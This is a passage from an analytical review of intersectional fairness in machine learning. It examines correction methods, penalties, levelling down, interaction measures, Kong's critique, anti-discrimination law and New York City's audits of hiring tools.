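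They also prove that the subgroup with the largest size-weighted violation is the one whose share of approved people differs most from its share of rejected people. At the checkerboard lender, Black men, whose violation is 0.125, are half of the approved applicants and none of the rejected ones.

### Correcting one attribute after another

A simpler idea is to correct a model's scores for race, then correct the result for sex. *A Sequentially Fair Mechanism for Multiple Sensitive Attributes* (Hu, Ratz and Charpentier, 2023) does this after training. To correct for sex, the method finds each person's rank among people of the same sex, then gives them the average of the women's and men's scores at that rank, weighted by group size. For example, a woman at the 30th percentile of women's scores gets the weighted average of the women's and men's 30th-percentile scores. Both sexes then have the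 same distribution of scores.

The order of the corrections can affect the final scores, although Hu and colleagues state that it does not and that the final scores should equal those from correcting all subgroups at once. Suppose women score 50 and men score 60, whatever their race, with tiny random differences to break ties. Most of the women are Black and most of the men are white. The table gives average scores.

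| Subgroup | People | Original | After race | After race, then sex | After sex, then race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 40 | 50 | 53.8 | 55.6 | 55 |
| Black men | 10 | 60 | 60 | 57.5 | 55 |
| White women | 10 | 50 | 50 | 52.5 | 55 |
| White men | 40 | 60 | 56.3 | 54.4 | 55 |

Correcting for sex first removes every gap. Correcting for race first and then for sex leaves Black people with an average of 56 and white people with 54, because the second correction partly undoes the first. The paper's argument relies on averaging distributions in stages, but women's scores as a whole are a mixture of Black and white women's scores, not the rank-by-rank average that the method calculates.

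The checkerboard is a worse case because its score distributions are already equal by race and by sex, so neither correction changes anything, in either order. The unfairness measure that Hu and colleagues use would not detect the remaining unfairness between subgroups, since it adds up the gaps for each attribute separately.

Race and sex are nearly unrelated in most populations, so the order of correction may matter little. In census data on 600,041 people from ten southern states, sequentially correcting income predictions for both attributes reduced the summed gap from 0.354 to 0.009. The F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate, fell from 0.753 to 0.730. A standard constrained-training method reached the same F1 score but left a gap of 0.207 and took 355 seconds instead of 11. In a dataset with ten sensitive attributes and 4,464 records, however, the sequential method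 left a summed gap of 1.05. The small sample, the relationships between the attributes, or both may explain this.

Hu and colleagues prefer correcting for each attribute in a separate step to using a single variable for all subgroups, because a decision-maker can then see what each correction does and give one attribute priority. However, correcting only for race lowered the predicted incomes of women outside the racial minority, who already had lower incomes than men. Adding a correction for gender about one-sixth as large as the one for race kept women's average prediction constant. A joint method doesn't let a decision-maker adjust each correction separately, but it does correct the checkerboard pattern.

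### A penalty on mutual information

Instead of imposing limits, an engineer can add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. Monnier and colleagues do this with MIFair, using the mutual information between the prediction and the whole set of sensitive attributes A. For demographic parity, training minimises

L + η × Σ P(a, y) × log[P(a, y) / (P(a) × P(y))],

where L is the usual loss, the sum covers every subgroup a and prediction y, and η sets the strength of the penalty. For equal opportunity, the same formula applies to people whose true outcome is favourable.

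MIFair estimates P(a, y) by adding up predicted probabilities, because counting yes-or-no predictions would make the penalty jump as the model changes. A Black woman with a 30 percent predicted chance of a high income counts as 0.3 of a favourable prediction and 0.7 of an unfavourable one.

Small training batches are a problem here, as they may have been for difFOCI. Monnier and colleagues tested MIFair on the Adult data with race, sex and relationship status, each reduced to two values. The eight subgroups ranged from 2 to 48 percent of the data. A batch of 256 people would contain about five from the smallest subgroup, and only those with high incomes would count for equal opportunity. With yes-or-no predictions and natural logarithms, chance differences would add about 0.014 to the penalty on average in such a batch, nearly four times the 0.0037 measured for the model trained without a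 penalty. Predicted probabilities are less noisy, but the researchers still used all 33,916 training records as a single batch. This was practical for a network with 16 hidden units but would not be for a very large model.

With a strong enough penalty, the gaps between all pairs of subgroups fell below 20 percentage points, the researchers' threshold for acceptable fairness. Demographic parity required an η of about 0.16. Equal opportunity required about 13, and the results were weaker for non-white subgroups, which had few high earners. The threshold is loose given that only a quarter of people have high incomes, since a model could meet it while predicting a high income for nobody in one subgroup and for almost 20 percent of another.

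The choice of criterion also matters. When the penalty covered only differences in accuracy, those differences shrank, but some gaps in equal opportunity grew.

Monnier and colleagues also compared MIFair with an earlier method that penalises the sum of each subgroup's distance from the overall rate. This comparison used more race categories, which gave 20 subgroups. Without a penalty, accuracy was 84.6 percent and subgroups were on average 5.5 points from the overall rate. At the strongest reported setting, MIFair reduced the average distance to about 1 point, with an accuracy of 78.8 percent. The earlier method reduced it to 0.4 points, but its accuracy fell to 60.2 percent, below the 75 percent achieved by predicting a low income for everyone.

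Mutual information also weights subgroups by size. If a model predicts a high income for 25 percent of people overall but 5 percent of one subgroup, that subgroup adds about 0.07 to the penalty if it makes up 48 percent of the population, and about 0.003 if it makes up 2 percent.

### A penalty that ignores gaps due to chance

A penalty on every measured gap also penalises sampling noise. A flexible model can then sacrifice accuracy to close gaps that exist only in the training sample. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* calls this fairness overfitting and introduces a method, SAFER, that penalises only the part of a gap that chance is unlikely to explain. For each subgroup, the main penalty is roughly

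max(0, |gap| − 1.96 × standard error),

with the corner at zero smoothed so that training can use it. Suppose a subgroup's rate is 10 points below everyone else's, and the rates are near 30 percent. With 500 people in the subgroup, the margin of error is about 4 points, so the penalty applies to the other 6. With 20 people, the margin is about 20 points and the penalty nearly disappears.

Training could reduce the penalty by increasing the standard error instead of closing the gap. SAFER therefore treats the margin as fixed during each training step and recalculates it afterwards. It also bases the margin on a likelihood-ratio test, because the usual standard error can shrink to zero in tiny subgroups.

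SAFER smooths decisions differently from MIFair. If one group's predicted probabilities are all 49 percent and another's are all 51 percent, the averages differ by only 2 percentage points, but with a cut-off of 50 percent the model approves nobody in the first group and everybody in the second. SAFER passes each probability through a steep curve centred on the cut-off, which brings the training penalty closer to the gap in actual decisions.

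The experiments compared methods at settings that at least halved the statistically certified gap in equal opportunity. On the Adult data, SAFER had a log-loss of 0.383, compared with 0.411 for a penalty on all measured gaps. On the other four datasets, SAFER's log-loss was lower by 0.001 to 0.009. The measure somewhat favours SAFER because it does not count the other methods' reductions in real but uncertified gaps.

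The clearest evidence for the significance test comes from a German credit dataset with only 500 training records in 32 subgroups, where the test could certify almost no gaps. SAFER's log-loss stayed near 0.53 even with a strong penalty. Without the test, training penalized gaps that may have been noise, and log-loss rose to 0.69, the same as predicting a 50 percent probability for everyone.

SAFER includes a small penalty that applies even to gaps that are not statistically significant, because otherwise training nearly stops once gaps approach the margin of error. On data about reoffending, the average certified gap was 0.018 with this penalty and 0.06 without it. But the penalty is weak and may do little for a small subgroup.

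### Levelling down

All these constraints and penalties compare groups with one another or with the average, so a model can satisfy them by treating the better-off group worse, which is called *levelling down*. For example, a lender that rejects everyone satisfies demographic parity for every subgroup.

Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Without Leveling Down*, give an example with true positive rates. One model finds 50 percent of the qualified people in its worst-off group and 60 percent in its best-off group. Another finds 65 and 95 percent. The second is better for both groups, but the first scores better on differential fairness (0.18 against 0.38, where lower is fairer) because the measure depends only on the ratio between the two groups' rates. Overall accuracy may not reveal the harm either, because when there are many subgroups, the best-off and worst-off may contain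 few people.

The researchers compared four fairness methods with ordinary training. One task was to recognise smiles in photographs of celebrities, with 16 subgroups defined by sex and by labels for youth, attractiveness and pale skin. The table gives the share of unsmiling people whom the model labelled as smiling.

| Method | Best-off subgroup | Worst-off subgroup | Differential fairness score |
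|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8% | 36% | 0.36 |
| Adversarial | 7% | 32% | 0.31 |
| FairGrad | 14% | 39% | 0.34 |
| INLP | 9% | 34% | 0.32 |
| Fair MixUp | 8% | 37% | 0.38 |

FairGrad, which weights groups differently during training, improved the fairness score but made results worse for both the best-off and worst-off subgroups. Adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to recover the sensitive attributes, improved results for both, so levelling down is avoidable. Maheshwari and colleagues also count INLP as levelling down, but its result for the best-off subgroup was only one point worse, which is about as much as results vary between runs.

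The benefits also shrank as the number of attributes grew. In the celebrity data, the best method improved the worst-off group's rate over ordinary training by 26 points with one sensitive attribute and by 3 points with four. Adding attributes leaves each subgroup with fewer training examples, which probably limits what any method can do for it.

Maheshwari and colleagues respond with a new measure, not a training method. If w is the model's performance for the worst-off group and b its performance for the best-off, the score is

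α × (1 − w) + (1 − α) × (1 − b) / (1 − w),

and lower is supposed to be fairer. The first part is the worst-off group's error rate, so harming that group raises the score. The second part is meant to measure inequality, but as printed it works backwards. It equals 1 when the groups are treated equally and falls to 0 as the best-off group approaches perfection.

The paper is inconsistent on this point. Its stated α of 0.81, where its two example models change places, is correct only if the second part of the formula is 1 minus the printed ratio, but the results in its tables match the printed formula. In the celebrity data, Fair MixUp has the worst differential fairness score, yet the new measure ranks it fairest when α is 0 and only inequality should count. This inconsistency does not affect the error rates in the table above, which are better evidence of levelling down than the combined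 score.

To avoid levelling down, an engineer could train the model to meet a minimum standard for every subgroup, as in the sufficiency tests described earlier, or to perform as well as possible for the worst-off subgroup.

### Combining several interventions

Engineers can reweight the data before training, add a penalty during training, and move the cut-offs afterwards. *FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026) tested such methods alone and in combination on seven types of model. The main real-world task was to predict strokes within two years among 11,160 American patients with an irregular heartbeat, with subgroups defined by race and gender.

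On artificial data with known biases, the methods mostly worked, and combinations reduced gaps more than single methods did. On the patient data, most attempts failed:

| | Single methods | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reduced the equalised-odds gap | 22.3% | 26.2% |
| Average change in that gap | +7.2 points | +16.3 points |
| Runs that reduced the demographic-parity gap | 27.4% | 26.2% |
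| Average change in that gap | +6.1 points | +15.9 points |

Souligne and colleagues conclude that interventions interact non-additively, meaning that their combined effect is not the sum of their separate effects. In one example, adding a cut-off adjustment to a random forest trained on reweighted data with balanced samples from each group lowered its demographic-parity gap from 1.2 to 0.6 points but raised its equalised-odds gap from 1.4 to 1.8.

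The averages are weaker evidence that the methods interact. Combinations of two or three methods did about twice as much damage as single methods, which is roughly what adding their separate effects would predict. A direct test would compare each combination with the sum of its methods' separate effects, but the published tables do not include that comparison.

Some of the successes may also be due to chance. The best random forest combination reduced the equalised-odds gap from 6.3 to 1.4 points. The test set had 679 Black patients, and about 15 percent of all test patients had strokes. If the rate was similar among Black patients, Black men and Black women each had only about 50 strokes, and the standard error of the true positive rate in either subgroup would be about 7 points. Choosing the best of many combinations on such data tends to overstate the improvement.

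### Which features a constrained model uses

None of these papers appears to list the features its constrained models relied on. Souligne and colleagues used 385 clinical features but report only performance and fairness. Němeček and colleagues came closest with an experiment that penalized a linear model for each feature it used, while keeping the subgroup constraints. On average, this set 54 percent of the coefficients to zero, or 76 percent when the constraints covered groups defined by weighted sums, mostly with similar accuracy. They did not name the features or repeat the experiment with constraints on race and sex separately, so their result cannot be compared with the difFOCI census result.

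There is a theoretical reason to expect the model to keep different features. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2025) derives the most accurate classifier that satisfies limits on every subgroup's gap. If the model may use race and sex, the best classifier has a separate cut-off for each subgroup, as in the learner's example above. If it may not use them, the cut-off depends on the probability that the person belongs to each subgroup, given their other features.

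In the earlier example, the cut-off was 27.5 percent for Black women and 52.5 percent for everyone else. A model without access to race or sex would use a cut-off of 40 percent for an applicant whose other features indicate an even chance of being a Black woman. Postcode and first name would help the model estimate that chance, even if they did not help it predict repayment.

A joint constraint on outcomes can therefore lead a model to use the proxies that a proxy test would remove. This would raise approval rates for a disadvantaged subgroup, but the model would still treat applicants differently because of their postcodes. Removing the proxies first makes it harder for the model to apply a lower cut-off to the applicants who need it, so meeting the same constraint may reduce accuracy more.

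## Whether the measures detect discrimination specific to an intersection

A large gap between subgroups does not show how the gap arose. Suppose a lender approves 80 percent of white men, 70 percent of white women and 60 percent of Black men. White women's approval rate is 10 points lower than white men's, and Black men's is 20 points lower. If these two disadvantages add up, the lender will approve 80 − 10 − 20 = 50 percent of Black women, and the disadvantage is *additive*. If the lender approves only 30 percent, the additional 20-point shortfall is *non-additive* disadvantage, which statisticians call an interaction.

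The largest gap is 30 points in the first case and 50 in the second, so both count as unfair under a measure of the largest gap. The 50-point gap does not prove an interaction, because separate disadvantages of 20 and 30 points would also add up to 50.

### Why the answer depends on the scale

Disadvantages can also multiply. White women's approval rate is seven-eighths of white men's, and Black men's is three-quarters, which predicts 80 × 7/8 × 3/4 = 52.5 percent for Black women. Other common scales give other predictions:

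| Scale | Predicted rate for Black women | If the actual rate is 50% | If the actual rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences in approval rates | 50.0% | As predicted | 20.0 points worse |
| Ratios of approval rates | 52.5% | 2.5 points worse | 22.5 points worse |
| Ratios of the odds of approval | 46.7% | 3.3 points better | 16.7 points worse |
| Ratios of rejection rates | 40.0% | 10.0 points better | 10.0 points worse |

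If Black women's approval rate is 50 percent, they do worse than predicted on one scale and better on two others, but if it is 30 percent, they do worse on all four. An analyst who uses logistic regression to test for an interaction is using the odds scale, perhaps without having considered the choice.

The checkerboard lender shows an interaction on every scale. Women do worse than men among Black applicants but better among white ones, and changing the scale cannot reverse the direction of either difference.

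An interaction in the rates can appear even if nothing was aimed at the subgroup. Roy, Horstmann and Ntoutsi (2023), in *Multi-dimensional discrimination in Law and Machine Learning*, give height requirements as an example of disadvantages that add up, since average height differs by sex and by nationality. Suppose men and women average 180 and 167 cm in one country and 172 and 159 cm in another, with a standard deviation of 7 cm in each group. The differences in average height are exactly additive. But if a job requires a height of 165 cm, 98 percent of men and 61 percent of women from the first country qualify, compared with 84 percent of men and 20 percent of women from the second. Adding the differences would predict 47 percent for women from the second country, so the cut-off alone creates an interaction of 27 percentage points.

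Conversely, an employer who holds a stereotype about Black women in particular might hire them at exactly the rate that the separate effects of race and sex predict.

### An experiment with simulated discrimination

Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, tested whether existing measures distinguish these kinds of disadvantage. They define the interaction as

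Δ = P(Black women) − P(white women) − P(Black men) + P(white men),

where P is the rate of favourable decisions. In the lending example, Δ is 0 if the lender approves 50 percent of Black women and −0.2 if it approves 30 percent. Discrimination is "multiple", or additive, if race and gender each affect the overall rates and Δ is zero. It is "intersectional" if Δ is not zero but neither race nor gender has an effect on its own. It is "compounded" if all three effects are present.

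They then simulated loan decisions for five populations of 10,000 people, in which gender and race were independent coin flips. Each person had an education level, income, savings, and a requested loan amount and duration. The program approved people whose score passed a threshold, and it shifted the threshold by an amount that depended on these coefficients:

| Population | Gender | Race | Gender × race | Total for Black women |
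|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single-attribute | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Additive | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.75 |
| Interaction-only | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Compounded | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.18 | 3.08 |

They applied four measures to the decisions. *Demographic disparity* is 1 minus the ratio of the lowest subgroup rate to the highest. *Slift*, from Morina and colleagues, compares subgroups with one another by ratio, as differential fairness does, and *elift* compares each subgroup with the overall rate. The fourth measure is the size-weighted gap of Kearns and colleagues.

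All four measures were near zero without bias. They were progressively higher in the single-attribute, interaction-only, additive and compounded populations. In separate runs, all four rose steadily as the researchers strengthened either the additive effects or the interaction. The researchers also trained a logistic regression on three-quarters of each population and applied eight measures to its predictions for the rest. Scores were again higher in the populations with additive effects.

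Kanubala and Valera conclude that the measures respond more strongly to additive than to non-additive discrimination and cannot separate the two. They warn that audits may therefore underestimate harm that occurs only at an intersection. They recommend causal methods that would divide a disparity into the effect of each attribute and the effect of their interaction.

### What the experiment supports

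The measures cannot distinguish the two kinds of discrimination. The four applied to the decisions use only the subgroups' rates and sizes, and when the subgroups are equal in size, they depend only on the highest, lowest and overall rates. The three invented lenders below each have equally sized subgroups and a largest gap of 30 points. The slift and elift scores are natural logarithms, and "WM" stands for white men, "BW" for Black women, and so on.

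| Lender | WM | WW | BM | BW | Demographic disparity | Slift | Elift | Size-weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 0.375 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.038 |
| Only Black women differ | 80% | 80% | 80% | 50% | 0.375 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.056 |
| Checkerboard | 50% | 80% | 80% | 50% | 0.375 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.038 |

The additive lender and the checkerboard lender get the same score on every measure. The lender that disadvantages only Black women scores the same or higher. So the claim that the measures are more sensitive to additive discrimination does not hold when the largest gap is the same.

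The simulated populations probably had gaps of different sizes. If the two kinds of error were about equally common, the trained classifiers' accuracy and F1 scores imply overall approval rates of roughly 46 percent without bias, 50 percent in the interaction-only population and 63 percent in the additive one. If so, Black women's approval rate rose by about 17 points in the interaction-only population and about twice as much in the additive one. The published coefficients do not explain this difference, since their total for Black women is lower in the additive population. Because approval rates rose, the simulated bias seems to have favoured women and Black applicants. That is an odd way to model discrimination, though it matters little to measures that ignore which group is ahead.

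The interaction-only population also does not meet the paper's definition of purely intersectional discrimination. The product of gender and race is 1 only for Black women, so only their approval rate changes. But Black women are half of all women and half of all Black people, so the average rates for both groups change too, which makes this compounded discrimination by the paper's definitions. The experiment did not include the checkerboard, which would be purely intersectional.

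The figures also use min–max scaling, which sets each measure's lowest score among the five populations to 0 and its highest to 1. A score near zero for the unbiased population therefore shows only that the other populations scored higher, and is weak evidence of whether the measure reports discrimination where there is none.

### Whether a measure should depend on the cause

Kanubala and Valera ask whether a measure of intersectional fairness should detect any disparity between subgroups or only those that arise from an interaction. There is a good case for detecting any disparity. If a lender approves 80 percent of white men and 50 percent of Black women, the women lose the same number of loans whether the gap is the sum of separate race and gender disadvantages or comes from a disadvantage specific to Black women. A measure that ignored additive gaps would give the first lender in the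 table a perfect score.

The cause still matters for choosing a remedy, because separate corrections for race and for sex can remove an additive disadvantage but not the checkerboard. To tell the two apart, an auditor can calculate Δ from the same four rates and report it next to the largest gap, although estimating Δ reliably takes more data. Kanubala and Valera say the existing measures "remain valuable", so their proposal is best read as a request to report a second figure with them.

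### Kong's critique of parity

A more fundamental objection is that no comparison of subgroup rates captures what intersectionality means. In *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, the philosopher Youjin Kong (2022) criticises the view that an algorithm is intersectionally fair if some statistic is about equal across all combinations of protected attributes.

Kong first argues that this view combines categories, such as race and gender, when it should examine how forms of oppression, such as racism and sexism, work together. She discusses the face-analysis services that made most of their errors on darker-skinned women. A developer could blame a shortage of such women in the training photographs, but Kong asks why they were missing. She points to the assumptions of the people who collect images, the scarcity of Black women among developers, and a labour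 market in which poorly paid workers cannot question their instructions, none of which changes when the test data are divided into finer subgroups.

Kong also sees a dilemma about how far to divide groups. If division continues down to individuals, the measure no longer provides information about women of colour. Stopping earlier, at subgroups large enough for reliable statistics, is in her view a new form of fairness gerrymandering, because oppression may be the reason a group is rare in the data. Some groups do not appear in the data at all. She cites the designer Sasha Costanza-Chock's account of airport body scanners, whose operators must press a button for "male" or "female". Without a nonbinary category, no one can compare the system's false-alarm rates for nonbinary passengers.

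Finally, Kong denies that equal rates are always fair. In her example, 30 white men and 3 Black women apply to a graduate programme in philosophy, a field in which very few Black women have earned a doctorate. Admitting a third of each group would mean 10 white men and 1 Black woman, which would reproduce the imbalance. She thinks a fair algorithm might admit two or all three of the women. Other harms, such as search results that demean Black girls, involve no allocation. She calls removing statistical disparities "weak" fairness and using algorithms to challenge oppression "strong" fairness. For example, a tool that predicts reoffending could help decide who needs support instead of who stays in prison.

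Kong anticipates the objection that ending oppression is not the job of computer scientists. She agrees that the job is not theirs alone and proposes that they work with affected communities and other disciplines. She also calls parity among subgroups "a step forward".

A better reply is that subgroup statistics are evidence about oppression and need not define justice. Kong's own account of face analysis begins with error rates by skin type and gender, and without them there would have been nothing to explain. Her first argument also helps with the dilemma. If researchers choose subgroups because history and testimony show that their members face particular barriers, the choice is open to dispute but is not arbitrary in the way that a minimum sample size is. The admissions example is an argument against equal rates as a target, but someone who prefers a different target still has to measure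 the rates.

This reply does not cover groups that nobody records, or harms that do not show up in approval rates. It also leaves open who should act on the statistics. A company can equalise its error rates and do nothing more, which is what Kong worries about.

### Combined grounds in American law

Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment, lists race, colour, religion, sex and national origin but does not mention combinations. The trial court in *DeGraffenreid* refused to combine these attributes in 1976, but later courts have been more willing. In *Lam v. University of Hawai'i* (1994), the Ninth Circuit held that a court could not reject an Asian woman's claim merely because the employer had looked favourably on an Asian man and a white woman. California amended its civil rights laws in 2024 to cover combinations explicitly. Kanubala and Valera therefore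 overgeneralise about the United States when they write that American and European law often accepts intersectional claims only if they can be split into separate effects.

A plaintiff who has the right to bring a combined claim still needs statistics to prove it. Statistics matter most in cases of *disparate impact*, where a rule that mentions no protected trait has unequal effects. Federal support for such cases has weakened. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* that a federal memo in June 2026 argued that enforcing disparate impact contradicts Title VII. But Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991, so a memo cannot repeal it.

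### Combined grounds in European law

EU employment law also protects only a closed list of grounds: racial or ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. As Roy and colleagues explain, the preambles of two directives from 2000 mention that women may suffer "multiple discrimination", without defining it. Someone with an additive disadvantage can usually still bring a separate claim on each ground.

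*Parris v. Trinity College Dublin* (2016) showed the gap in protection. A pension scheme paid a survivor's pension only if the member had married or entered a civil partnership before turning 60. David Parris had a male partner and turned 60 in 2006, years before Irish law recognised same-sex partnerships, so he could not have met the condition. The European Court of Justice found no unlawful discrimination by sexual orientation and none by age. It also held that combining the two grounds could not create a new category of discrimination where neither was established alone. This analysis considers each attribute separately, so the checkerboard lender would also pass it.

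Legislators have since gone further than the court. Roy and colleagues note that Spain passed a law covering intersectional discrimination in 2022. Wolters's *Beyond Silos* describes a European Parliament resolution of the same year that called for a more integrated approach across the EU, where legislation generally treats each ground separately. The EU's Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 defines intersectional discrimination as discrimination based on sex combined with another protected ground, and member states had until June 2026 to put it into national law. But the directive covers only pay. It does not oblige employers to collect data on grounds other than sex, so a worker may have a claim but lack the figures needed to show a disparity.

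### New York City's rules on hiring tools

New York City requires statistics on combined groups. Its Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the auditor of a tool that selects candidates calculates each category's *impact ratio*, which is its selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected category. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each category that scores above the median for all applicants instead of the selection rate.

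The auditor must do this separately for the sexes, for the racial and ethnic categories, and for their combinations. In the official example, which has 2,571 applicants, the lowest impact ratio is 0.979 by sex and 0.84 by race, both above the 0.8 threshold of the 80 percent rule. Of the 14 combined categories, only Native American women have a ratio below 0.8. Their ratio is 0.789, and the tool selected 7 of the 17 who applied.

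The rule allows the auditor to leave that ratio out, because an auditor may exclude any category that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, and these 17 people make up 0.7 percent. The published summary must still give the reason for the exclusion and the category's size and selection rate, so a reader could calculate the ratio. The ratio also warrants caution on statistical grounds, because selecting one more of the 17 women would have raised it to 0.90.

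But a percentage is a poor test of whether a group is large enough. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could exclude a category with 1,900 people, which is plenty for a reliable estimate. In the rule's second example, with 168 applicants, the auditor must include a category of four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men because they are 2.4 percent of the data. Three of the four score above the median, which ties them for the highest rate. Compared with that rate, ten of the 14 combined categories have ratios below 0.8. With groups of 4 to 20 people, chance alone could produce many of these low ratios.

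The rule does not require checking whether disadvantages add up, but readers can work this out from the published rates. In the first example, the tool selects 52.2 percent of white men, 51.2 percent of white women and 52.0 percent of Asian men. If the differences by sex and race added up, it would select 51.0 percent of Asian women, but it selects 45.8 percent. For Black women, the same calculation gives 41.0 percent and the actual figure is 45.7 percent, so they do better than the separate differences suggest. Both groups have an impact ratio of about 0.88, so the ratio does not show that one group does worse than the calculation predicts and the other does better.

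The department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an FAQ, explains that the law requires no specific action in response to an audit's results, even if a ratio is low. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and the department refers complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights. The department has set no standard for statistical significance. It also prohibits auditors from inferring applicants' race or sex, so people who do not state them are left out of the calculations.

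### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected the 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. In 53 percent of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from tables that divided applicants by race or by race and sex together, so an audit by sex alone would have missed every one. The published result does not separate these two kinds of table or show how many low ratios were due to chance in small categories.

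Auditors often used the 2 percent exception, mostly for Native Hawaiians, other Pacific Islanders, American Indians and Alaska Natives. Missing data affected many more people. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered those with known demographics. Gerchick and colleagues calculated a lower limit for each ratio by assuming that everyone with missing data belonged to the category in question and that the tool had selected none of them. This limit was below 0.8 for 70 percent of the ratios. They acknowledge that the assumption is extreme, and the figure fell to 28 percent when they distributed the people with missing data in proportion to those with known demographics.

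Some audits reveal little about how the tool treats real applicants. The law allows test data when real data is insufficient, and one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number generator. More than half of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rule requires.

### Enforcement

Many employers may not publish an audit. Consumer Reports' *New Research* reports that a search of the websites of 267 employers with open jobs in the city found 14 audit reports and 12 notices to applicants. The others may not have broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the rule covers their tools. It applies only to tools that outweigh or overrule other criteria or are the sole basis for a decision.

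Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that New York's State Comptroller released an audit in December 2025 that judged the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, says the department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found 17 possible violations at the same companies.

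The department promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI conducts bias audits, so stricter enforcement would probably bring it business. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (November 2026), the law firm WilmerHale told its clients to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department, which has gained money and staff under its new commissioner, Sam Levine. That forecast concerns the department's work as a whole. Even strict enforcement of Local Law 144 would only ensure that employers publish the ratios, since the law sets no minimum for any category.

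## What the surveys of intersectional fairness cover

Most general surveys of fairness in machine learning discuss combinations of attributes only briefly. Gohar and Cheng (2023) focus on them in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, published at IJCAI, a major AI conference. They present what they call the first taxonomy of intersectional fairness, but do not describe how they searched for papers.

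They sort the measures into six families:

| Family | What it limits |
|---|---|
| Subgroup fairness | The size-weighted gap between a subgroup's rate and the overall rate, as in the work of Kearns and colleagues |
| Calibration-based | Errors in predicted probabilities within each subgroup |
| Metric-based | Differences in the treatment of similar people |
| Differential fairness | The ratio between subgroups' rates, as in the work of Foulds and colleagues |
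| Max-min fairness | The disadvantage of the worst-off subgroup |
| Probabilistic fairness | How often subgroups' rates differ by more than a set amount, as in the work of Molina and Loiseau |

A model is calibrated if, for example, 60 percent of the people to whom it gives a 60 percent chance of repaying do repay. *Multicalibration* requires this, within a tolerance α, for every subgroup in a fixed collection:

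|E[c(x) × (y − v) | f(x) = v]| ≤ α,

where f(x) is the predicted chance, v is its value, y is the true outcome, and c(x) is 1 for members of the subgroup and 0 for everyone else. Suppose a lender gives 1,000 applicants a 60 percent chance. Twenty of them are Black women, and only six of these women repay, although the model predicted twelve. The violation is 6/1,000 = 0.006, which a tolerance of 0.01 would allow. This formula therefore gives small subgroups little weight, as the measure of Kearns and colleagues does.

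Metric-based measures don't need a list of subgroups. They require similar predictions for similar people, with exceptions for a small share of pairs, and so protect any subgroup larger than that share. But someone has to decide which differences between people count. If two applicants count as dissimilar because they live in different postcodes, the measure allows the model to treat them differently, even though postcode can act as a proxy for race.

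Gohar and Cheng divide training methods by whether they need the sensitive attributes. Methods that need them include the game between learner and auditor and penalties on mutual information. The other methods are for engineers who lack data on race or sex, often because of privacy laws, and reduce the loss for whichever groups the model serves worst. In one such method, a second network searches for regions of the data where the model makes many errors, and the training gives those regions more weight. The regions often matched subgroups such as Black women. Gohar and Cheng point out that this may fail when a subgroup's members can't be identified from their other features. Removing every proxy for race and sex would therefore make this method less effective.

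### The open problems and later work

Gohar and Cheng list seven open problems, including a lack of test cases for finding intersectional bias. Researchers have since begun to supply these for language models. *HInter* (2025) generates test inputs that vary race, gender or body characteristics, one at a time or in pairs, and counts how many of them produce biased results. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests six models on multiple-choice questions about people with combined identities, and repeats the runs to see whether the answers are consistent.

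| Open problem | Later work | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data on small subgroups | Structured regression, SureMap and size-adaptive tests | These methods do not detect severe disparities reliably in very small groups |
| Choosing which subgroups to protect | Exact search for the worst subgroup, by Němeček and colleagues | People still have to choose the attributes, and size weighting still favours large groups |
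| Training methods tied to one fairness measure | *Deep Fair Learning*, whose representations can feed any predictor | No comparison between joint and separate removal of attributes |
| Goals other than equal rates | Minimum standards for every group, from Himmelreich and colleagues | Choosing the minimum |
| Test cases for audits | *HInter* | Similar tests for other kinds of model |
| How bias spreads during development | Tests of common practices by Monjezi and colleagues | Each test used one sensitive attribute |
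| Evidence on how well the measures work | Simulations by Kanubala and Valera | Evidence from real decisions |

Researchers have made the most progress on estimation and the least on how bias spreads from one stage of development, such as feature selection, to the next.

### Roy, Horstmann and Ntoutsi on law and machine learning

Roy and colleagues compare EU discrimination law with research on machine learning. They also do not describe a search for papers. They cite a 2015 Eurobarometer poll in which about a quarter of the discrimination cases people reported involved more than one ground, and a 2010 finding by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights that 14 percent of respondents from ethnic minorities felt they had experienced such discrimination in the past year.

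Because EU law leaves "multiple discrimination" undefined, Roy and colleagues prefer "multi-dimensional discrimination" as the general term. They distinguish three types:

- In *cumulative* discrimination, each ground brings its own disadvantage, and the disadvantages add up.
- In *intersectional* discrimination, the grounds cannot be separated. A ban on headscarves, for example, affects Muslim women in particular.
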